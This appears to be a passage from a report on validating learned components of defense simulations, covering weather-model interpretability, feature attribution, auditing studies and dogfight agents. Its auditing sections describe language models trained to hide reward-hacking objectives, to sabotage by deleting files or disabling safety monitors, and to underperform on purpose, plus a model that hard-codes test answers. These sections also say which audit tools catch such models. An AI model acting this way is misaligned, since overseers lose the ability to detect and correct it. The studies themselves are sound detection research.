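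In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined GraphCast's internal values with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those values as combinations of a few patterns, called features. Their autoencoder had a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point on GraphCast's internal grid.

One feature followed tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones detected, and 1 is perfect.) Other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The model may infer the ice from the weather, but MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation.

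The same search on a GraphCast with random weights also returned features with daily and yearly cycles. Those cycles are in the weather data, so finding them in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced them. The trained network's features were much more closely related to weather, while the random network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. Some of the trained network's features followed GraphCast's internal grid, which has no physical meaning.

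A feature that is active in cyclones might be only a superficial detector of rotating air. To check, MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened or weakened the feature during a forecast, and the predicted storm became stronger or weaker in a physically consistent way. This response test inside the network is better evidence than the correlation, and it shows that GraphCast uses something like a cyclone in its calculations. It does not show how strong a storm can get before the feature stops working, which a user would need to know to rely on GraphCast for a gray swan.

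*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that standard autoencoders assume too simple a relation between features and a model's internal values, and proposes a more flexible version. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. A reviewer should therefore repeat the search for features before treating any of them as part of the model.

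### Whether newer models pass

Newer models do much better on some tests. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three of them with ECMWF's physics-based system on 178 cyclones. In the 2025 season, FGN predicted storm location better than the ECMWF system for about 90 percent of 41 storms, and GenCast did for 78 percent.

Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether winds rise as central pressure falls. They used a rank correlation, which is not affected if a model's winds are generally too weak. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's result is striking because its training scored each variable at each place separately and never directly rewarded a correct relation between them. They acknowledge, though, that a good correlation does not mean that the wind is right at any given pressure.

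Other weaknesses have lasted longer. GenCast, NeuralGCM (a hybrid with a conventional physics core) and Aurora all failed Selz and Craig's butterfly test in 2026. AI models also forecast record-breaking extremes less accurately than physics-based models (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026). *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models overall, but not rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

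WeatherNext Cyclones seems to have largely overcome the weak intensity forecasts of earlier models. That does not answer Sun and colleagues' question, because its training data included strong storms. Answering it would require retraining the model without those storms.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, suggest another source of test cases. They searched for small changes to the starting weather that would turn an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. With such changes, Hurricane Fiona of 2022 took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa lower. A military program could search for dangerous inputs in the same way, but experts would still have to judge whether the results are physically possible.

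Researchers are also combining individual checks into standard test suites. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) is a framework for evaluating physical consistency, and *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) focuses on the structure of extreme events. Such suites make models easier to compare, but developers may begin to train models to do well on the tests.

### When there is no theory to test against

Passing a response test is good evidence that the component responds correctly in conditions like those of the test, but unlike formal property checking, the test covers only the cases somebody ran. Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather on disturbances that were unlike anything in its training data but not extreme. Sun and colleagues tested FourCastNet on Category 5 storms, which were extreme, and it failed. A program that needs evidence about both unfamiliar and extreme conditions has to test both.

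All the response tests on weather models relied on established physics. There is much less established theory about enemy tactics. Experts can still write tests based on the limits of the equipment, such as checking that a simulated aircraft never turns more tightly than its airframe allows or keeps flying without fuel. They can also test for symmetry, since an attack from the left over open sea should mirror an attack from the right.

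If a test doubles the number of missiles on the defending ship, the attacker might stay away, send more aircraft or strike sooner. Experts will disagree about which response is right, and the enemy may not have decided, so a test based on one expert's answer measures only agreement with that expert.

Withholding training data is still possible as a test, since it requires records rather than theory. A program could train its simulated attackers without one squadron's recordings, or without the most aggressive attacks, and check whether the component predicts the omitted behavior. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would be weaker evidence than in meteorology, because cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific obey the same physics, while two air forces may have different doctrine, training and orders.

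## Models with planted flaws: blind tests of interpretability methods

Testing physical responses works when an expert knows the right response, and withholding training data works when the developer knows what to withhold. A reviewer who receives a finished component may know neither. For example, the reviewer of the ship-defense network does not know that humid air is a proxy for a good radar crew.

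Researchers can reproduce this position by planting a flaw. One group trains a network to rely on something it shouldn't, and a second group, which doesn't know what the first did, looks for flaws. The first group can then count how often the second finds the planted flaw and how often it reports a flaw in a sound network.

### Three ways to score inputs

DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests feature attribution for checking that a model decides for the right reasons. Saliency, Shapley values and LIME are three common methods, and they can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose an invented radar network takes only the target's cross-section and the relative humidity, and predicts these ranges:

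| Cross-section | 40% humidity | 80% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m² | 100 km | 106 km |
| 10 m² | 178 km | 190 km |

For each target, the range rises in a straight line from 40 to 70 percent humidity, then stays level. A reviewer wants to know why the network predicts 190 km for the large target in humid air.

Saliency is the slope of the output at that point, or how fast the prediction changes when one input changes very slightly. The line is level at 80 percent humidity, so humidity has a saliency of zero there.

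Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The reviewer picks a baseline, here the small target in dry air, and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. If size goes first, it adds 78 km and humidity then adds 12. If humidity goes first, it adds 6 km and size then adds 84. Averaging over the two orders gives 81 km for size and 9 km for humidity, which together account for the whole difference of 90 km. For n inputs, the share of input i is

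φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Twenty inputs require 1,048,576 predictions. This is easy for a small network, but programs estimate the shares from a sample when the model is slower.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the network on altered copies of the case and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. If the copies have humidities of 75, 80 and 85 percent, the fitted line is level. If they have humidities of 60, 80 and 100 percent, the network predicts 186, 190 and 190 km, and the line rises 0.1 km per percentage point.

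The three scores for humidity's contribution are zero, 9 km, and 0.1 km per point, and all are calculated correctly. Moving the Shapley baseline to humid air would cut humidity's share from 9 km to zero. A reviewer who receives a single score should ask which method, baseline and neighborhood produced it. None of the scores would show whether the network learned the effect from moist air or from the crew on duty.

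### Tags, stripes and blur

Networks pick up accidental clues. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, and a well-known demonstration from 2016 used LIME to show that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Demonstrations like this made feature attribution look like a good way to find such clues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether feature attribution works for someone who doesn't know what the clue is.

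The researchers planted three clues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty, so a network that estimates bone age could recognize that group by the tag. To confirm that a network relied on a clue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other groups. This switched the prediction to the group associated with the clue more than 85 percent of the time in networks they classed as flawed, and less than 10 percent of the time in those they classed as normal.

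Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not Shapley values or LIME. For an image, each method produces a map that scores every pixel. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as highly similar. They did this for flawed networks and, to check for false alarms, for normal networks that ignored the tag.

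| Method | Bone age, flawed | Bone age, normal | Dogs, flawed | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about equally in flawed and normal networks, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more in networks that ignored it. The scores for flawed networks therefore look encouraging only when viewed alone, and a reviewer who saw a bright tag on such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew about it.

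A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. For these images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from flawed and normal networks. With guided backpropagation on bone age, the maps had a similarity of 0.75, so the flawed network would have looked normal. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps differed considerably. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown tag. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, but a reviewer rarely has a normal version of the network for comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that is absent from the image. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a different way to measure detection of unknown clues, concludes that some explanations may be effective.

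Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the reviewer defines with examples, such as striped images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but when they supplied only medical concepts, the flawed and normal networks looked alike. Another method, which ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction, also needed an input containing the planted clue to detect it.

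The most useful evidence for a review board comes from their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not warned | Flawed, not warned | Flawed, warned about possible clues |
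|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Maps and concept scores made participants who had received no warning somewhat more hesitant about the flawed classifier, but only those who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected it.

These experiments used image classifiers and methods that were already common in 2022. The planted clues were also very strong, whereas the humidity pattern changes the radar network's predictions by only about 6 percent. Feature attribution would probably give humidity a moderate score, which wouldn't seem odd to a radar engineer because humidity does affect radar. The crew would get no score because it isn't an input. The method suits a reviewer who already suspects a particular flaw, for example that the network uses the serial number of the recording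 equipment.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Later experiments planted flaws in language models and gave the people searching for them much more to examine. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways its developers did not intend, and then trained it further to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

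Four attempts are too few to establish which method works, and nobody can repeat the game after hearing the answer. In July 2025 a follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the teams with an AI agent that could start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools on its internal values. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. A review board could copy this by having its members examine a component separately before they meet.

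Anthropic found that both the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's behavior.

The agent searched the training examples themselves, and a datasheet summarizing them might well have left out the one that mattered. This is a reason for a defense program to keep the raw records and let reviewers search them, even when the documentation is good. The exact success rates deserve some caution, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

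### Fourteen hidden behaviors in 56 models

One planted objective can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations on AI safety, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behavior.

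An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a more lenient standard than would be used in an accreditation review.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
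| Continuing from an imposed opening, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the second model to write prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the attempts where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

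Tools that read or change internal values had mixed results. On models trained from documents with the weaker concealment method, the agent succeeded in an average of 46.9 percent of attempts with the five such tools, against 40.2 percent with chat alone. Without the honesty adjustment, which reduced success, the average for the other four was about 51 percent. On models with the stronger concealment training, the internal tools on average did slightly worse than chat. The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, succeeding in 22.2 percent of attempts averaged over all tools.

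AuditBench gave the agent no access to the training data, so it can't show whether reading the data works better than reading the model's internals. But one of its best tools recovered some of the data indirectly. When the agent had a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model that favored Anthropic's researchers produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training examples. This exposed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker concealment training, and none of the internal tools helped. Similarly, a reviewer could have a component that generates flight paths produce a few thousand of them and notice that none goes below 1,500 metres.

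Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at cases where a tool produced the right evidence and the agent still failed. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that found the cyclone feature in GraphCast, returned a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one among so many possibilities is hard. Adebayo and colleagues had found much the same in their experiment with people and pictures of dogs.

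The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. The planted behaviors may also have been unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small, easily interpreted part of it. A habit that forms gradually during ordinary training, as the humidity pattern would, may be spread across more of the model.

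### Finding saboteurs and underperformers

A radar network isn't trained to hide its flaws, so an audit of models without concealment training is a closer comparison in that respect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting files or disabling safety monitors, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right, which would happen by coin toss with a probability of 1 in 32.

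Working alone, the tester clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but its averaged scores and summary did not show those cases. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Averages can also hide rare, large errors in results validation. If a component is wrong by 2 km in 99 percent of runs and by 50 km in the rest, its average error is only about 2.5 km, so a reviewer should look at the worst runs one by one.

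The auditor's task was easier than it would be in practice because the saboteurs made no effort to hide and misbehaved on some work unrelated to Anthropic. The two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the auditor suspicious of them, but not enough to call either a saboteur.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which one team trained some models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. In the first phase, the searchers missed one of the underperformers and suspected every harmless model. They then received permission to train the models further, on the theory that training might bring out hidden ability. This raised their suspicion of the model they had missed and lowered it for one of the harmless ones, but they were still unsuccessful overall. False accusations matter in accreditation too, because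 a program will soon stop listening to reviewers who flag every sound component for investigation.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Interpretability tools can also return an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance, so it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene in a network can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

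A reviewer can guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the component, as MacMillan and Ouellette did. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also raise the problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence singles out one explanation.

Suppose that in the summer records, every 10-point rise in humidity came with a 2-degree rise in temperature and a 1 km rise in the network's predicted range. One reviewer reports that the network adds 0.1 km per point of humidity, and another that it adds 0.5 km per degree. Both accounts match the network exactly on every record, but for a day that is 30 points more humid and no warmer, the first implies 3 km of extra range and the second implies none.

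The reviewers can settle this by running the network on such a day. A disagreement about what happens inside the network is harder to settle, because two descriptions of an internal part may both fit every case in which anyone has seen it active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example from a language model with 8 billion weights in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One of the model's neurons promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. Someone who studied only the neuron's triggers would therefore describe it differently from someone who studied its effects.

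### Neurons are more readable than researchers believed

A neuron, or hidden unit, is the smallest working part of a network. It combines its inputs into one number, the activation, and passes it on. Most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

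Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features are needed to describe a language model's computation at a time. In October, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper estimates that in a language model with 32 billion weights, about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

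Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were in the new version. The result held for versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds.

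Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other measurements support the essay's general direction. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. Facts involved many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

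However, a network with readable neurons is still hard to read if thousands of them act together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each word or part of a word so that their predictions hardly change. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A reviewer might understand each of those neurons and still be unable to say what relation they compute together.

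### Applying this to small simulator components

Simulator components are tiny by comparison. A radar network with twenty inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 5,569 weights and biases and 128 hidden units. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each hidden unit could look at all 128 in a little over four hours.

The units may not mean anything to a radar engineer. The 2026 findings come from images and language, which contain many things people have names for, such as cars and Gospels. A unit in the radar network's first layer computes a weighted sum of cross-section, humidity, antenna height and seventeen other inputs. Anyone can read the weights, but the combination may not correspond to any quantity in radar theory. Retraining with another random seed would probably produce different units.

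Palar and colleagues write that research on surrogate models and research on explaining AI have developed largely separately. In a search of the Scopus database, they found 8,097 publications from 2025 that combine "machine learning" with "interpretable". Publications that combine "surrogate model" with "interpretable" or "explainable" were scarce until about 2018 and are still far fewer.

Small size does make one kind of reading exact. In a network of this design, each of the 64 units in the last hidden layer adds its activation times a fixed weight to the predicted range:

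R = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

Here h is a unit's activation, w is its weight, and b is a constant. For any record, a reviewer can calculate how many kilometres each unit added or subtracted, then compare those contributions with facts from the ship's log that were never inputs to the network. If one unit adds about 6 km mainly on records from the best crew, the reviewer should investigate why.

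This search has the dead salmon problem. Comparing 64 units with 30 facts from the log makes 1,920 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about 96 of them would appear significant by chance if no real relation existed. The reviewer can repeat the search with the crew names shuffled among the flights to see how strong a match chance alone produces. For this pattern, comparing average ranges by crew would still be quicker.

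Small components also train in minutes, so a program can run its own planted-flaw test before it relies on a review. It could train ten networks on the original records and ten on altered records, for example with longer ranges substituted for those that one crew recorded on humid days. Reviewers who don't know which ten are flawed would then examine all twenty with the tools they plan to use on the real component. The test would measure their success only on flaws that somebody thought to plant, but at present most programs would have no measurement of how well their reviewers find flaws.

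An accreditation authority could use the result to decide how much weight to give a clean review. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the real component contains a flaw of the planted kind, and that the reviewers never report a flaw in a sound network. If the reviewers catch 35 percent of planted flaws, about the rate for the AuditBench agent with chat alone, a clean review lowers the chance of such a flaw from 50 to 39 percent. If they catch 90 percent, it lowers the chance to 9 percent.

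## Learned opponents: a reinforcement-learned pilot and a language-model commander

A program can test its reviewers on a radar network by altering some of the training records, but not every learned component has such records. A simulated pilot trained by trial and error generates its own experience as it flies. The vendor of a commercial language model that plays an enemy commander may not disclose the model's training text. With either opponent, a reviewer has no dataset to check for assumptions about how an enemy fights, and those assumptions can decide a study's result.

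### What shaped an air-combat agent

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could fly an F-16 in a simulated dogfight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second among eight finalists and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. If a defense program used this agent, which was built to win a contest, as the enemy fighter in a simulation, each of the team's design decisions would become an assumption about enemy pilots.

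In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that it collects more reward over time. Lockheed Martin's agent set its controls 50 times a second, and training drew on a store of up to five million past steps, or about 28 hours of flying. A reviewer can find the assumptions more easily in the design than by searching that store, because the agent, the simulator and the opponents produced the stored steps together.

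Three networks fly the aircraft. One steers to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two, an aggressive and a conservative shooter, mainly aim the gun. A fourth network, the selector, selects ten times a second which of the three is in control.

| Design decision | What the team chose | Assumption about an enemy pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | The same F-16 model for both aircraft | The enemy's aircraft handles like an F-16 |
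| Weapons | A gun that hits from 500 to 3,000 feet | The enemy has no missiles |
| Information | The opponent's exact position, speed and orientation | The enemy never loses sight of anyone |
| Altitude rule | An aircraft below 1,000 feet loses | The enemy won't escape by flying low |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per step | The enemy looks only seconds ahead |
| Training opponents | Thirty programs and the agent itself | The enemy is prepared for pilots who fight like these programs |
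| Reward terms | Position, closing speed, shots given and taken, altitude | The enemy wants these things and nothing else |

The agent is unsuitable for whole classes of study because of the information it received, as the information row shows. The simulator gave it noise-free data on an opponent in any direction, including directly behind it, while the human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and needed an icon to show where an unseen opponent was. A study of stealth or surprise that used this agent as the enemy would find that neither helped much.

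The altitude rule resembles the safety rules in recorded fleet exercises, but it is much easier to find because the reward includes an explicit penalty for flying low. The penalty reaches half its maximum at 1,300 feet.

The discount factor is an assumption about the enemy, though few developers would list it as one. It makes a reward count 1 percent less for each step of delay. For the networks that fly the aircraft, a reward five seconds away is therefore worth 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent of an immediate one. The selector takes longer steps, so it values the same reward at about 61 percent, but a reward one minute away at only 0.2 percent. Training therefore gave the agent practically no reason to retreat for a minute to lead a pursuer into a trap.

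### Reading the reward formula

A reviewer can sometimes predict behavior from the reward before the agent flies. The selector earned a reward for pointing its nose within about 1 degree of the opponent. At distances d below 1,950 feet, the reward was

5 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50))

Farther out, it stayed close to 5 until it dropped at around 2,900 feet. The simulator calculated the damage from a shot differently, as (3000 − d)/2500 per second.

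| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Share of full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | Almost 0% |
| 800 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 100% |

The reward formula gave the agent almost nothing for its most damaging shots. In the final, the agent appeared to break off its attacks inside 800 feet, while the winning agent, from Heron Systems, kept attacking head on. Pope and colleagues suspect this happened because they had given the aircraft ten times their normal health during training, which made a good position worth more than a quick hit. The low reward for damaging shots may be a simpler cause, which they don't mention, and both may have contributed. Either way, a simulation using this agent would contain an enemy that gives up its best shots.

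The inputs left out the opponent's remaining health, so the agent couldn't tell a crippled opponent from an undamaged one. The team admits that it "inadvertently" trained the agent to give away near victories.

Written rewards can also contain ordinary mistakes. The paper describes one term as a penalty for following an opponent too closely, but the printed formula penalizes distances above 800 feet. This is probably a misprint. A reviewer should still compare the formula with the code, which is possible because both are written down.

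However, a record of rewards, opponents and inputs describes what the agent had reason to learn, not what it learned. The rewards do not indicate that the conservative shooter would win more often against the most aggressive opponents (28 in 100 matches on average) than against the most defensive ones (22). Two versions of the full agent had the same design and differed only by a day of training, but over 300 test matches, one won 116 more than it lost and the other 134 more.

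Identical networks given identical inputs also produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when run on different graphics chips. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes reversed the result of a match, so the team cut off the extra decimal places in training. An accreditation record for such an agent should therefore name the hardware as well as the weights file.

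### A different aim from the one rewarded

An agent trained with a correct reward may still pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

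The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right because doing so had always earned the same reward as getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different aim. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, which is easier to notice because the agent gets stuck or dies.

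In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opened chests earned points. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. This is more worrying for a simulated enemy, because keys had never been a perfect substitute for the reward, only scarce and useful during training.

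Suppose a program trains simulated attack aircraft and rewards them for hitting a particular ship. If that ship sails at the center of the formation in every training run, the aircraft may learn to attack the center. A study might then move the ship to the edge and find it far safer there, because the attackers fly past it. Results validation with the ship in the center would not reveal the error, nor would reviewing the reward, because the reward is correct.

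A record of the training scenarios would help by showing that the ship's position never varied. Varying it in a small share of the scenarios can also help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But developers have to know what to vary, and varying it is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomized grid worlds could still learn the wrong aim. Agents did better when training concentrated on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score.

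### Turning a policy into rules

Researchers have also tried to rewrite trained agents as rules. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) recorded what a trained network did in many situations and fitted a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a speed is above some value, and each path ends in a "leaf" that gives an action. The tree could have up to 1,024 leaves.

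| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft (continuous controls) | 262 | 236 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did well on the simple tasks but lost 44 percent of the reward in running and 54 percent in walking. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains why copying an agent's actions can go wrong. A small error takes the copy into a situation the original would not have met, where the records offer less guidance and further errors follow. A five-minute dogfight at 50 actions a second contains 15,000 actions, so a copy that is right 99.9 percent of the time makes about 15 mistakes. Li and colleagues train the tree to avoid the most harmful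 mistakes instead of giving every action equal weight.

A tree with 1,024 leaves is also hard to read. Ringer and Tokic removed branches in steps and measured the reward after each cut. For the spacecraft, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78 percent of the network's reward, while a tree with 126 leaves kept 62 percent. The scores varied a lot between landings, so the smaller tree may not be better, but size evidently isn't a reliable guide to performance. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understand the trees.

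A program that wants readable rules for an opponent should run the tree in the simulation and discard the network, as with a formula from symbolic regression. The simulated enemy will fly somewhat worse, but reviewers can read how it decides. In Lockheed Martin's agent, the selector is the best part to convert because it chooses among only three behaviors, whose names a fighter pilot would understand. A rule might read "if the opponent is ahead and close, use the aggressive shooter." Rules for the networks underneath would set rudder angles from roll rates, and few pilots could judge them.

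### Language models in wargames

The written part of a language-model commander is much easier to read, because users describe the enemy commander in ordinary prose. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also built the AlphaDogfight simulator, has set up GenWar Lab to use such models in wargames. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), the lab uses commercial language models as advisers and enemy leaders in tabletop exercises. Its staff hope to run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. They also plan to create "adversary personas" to study how future conflicts might develop.

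A second GenWar tool connects a language model to AFSIM, an established military simulation based on written physics models. A player describes an action in ordinary language, and the software translates it into inputs for AFSIM. Reviewers can still examine the physics in the usual way, but the translation can add assumptions. If a player orders fighters to intercept some bombers without giving the number of fighters, their altitude or their speed, the software has to supply those values. A program should save the translated inputs so a reviewer can check what the language model filled in.

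Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reported that the lab's Maryland facility would open in 2026. NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting GenWar for classified networks and sensitive data about US adversaries, partly to model enemy behavior more precisely.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

The largest comparison with human experts gives a reason to doubt written personas. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a fictional US-China crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the US president over two moves, with 21 possible actions in total. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

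GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same materials. Each simulated whole teams of six, including their discussion, in 80 games per configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

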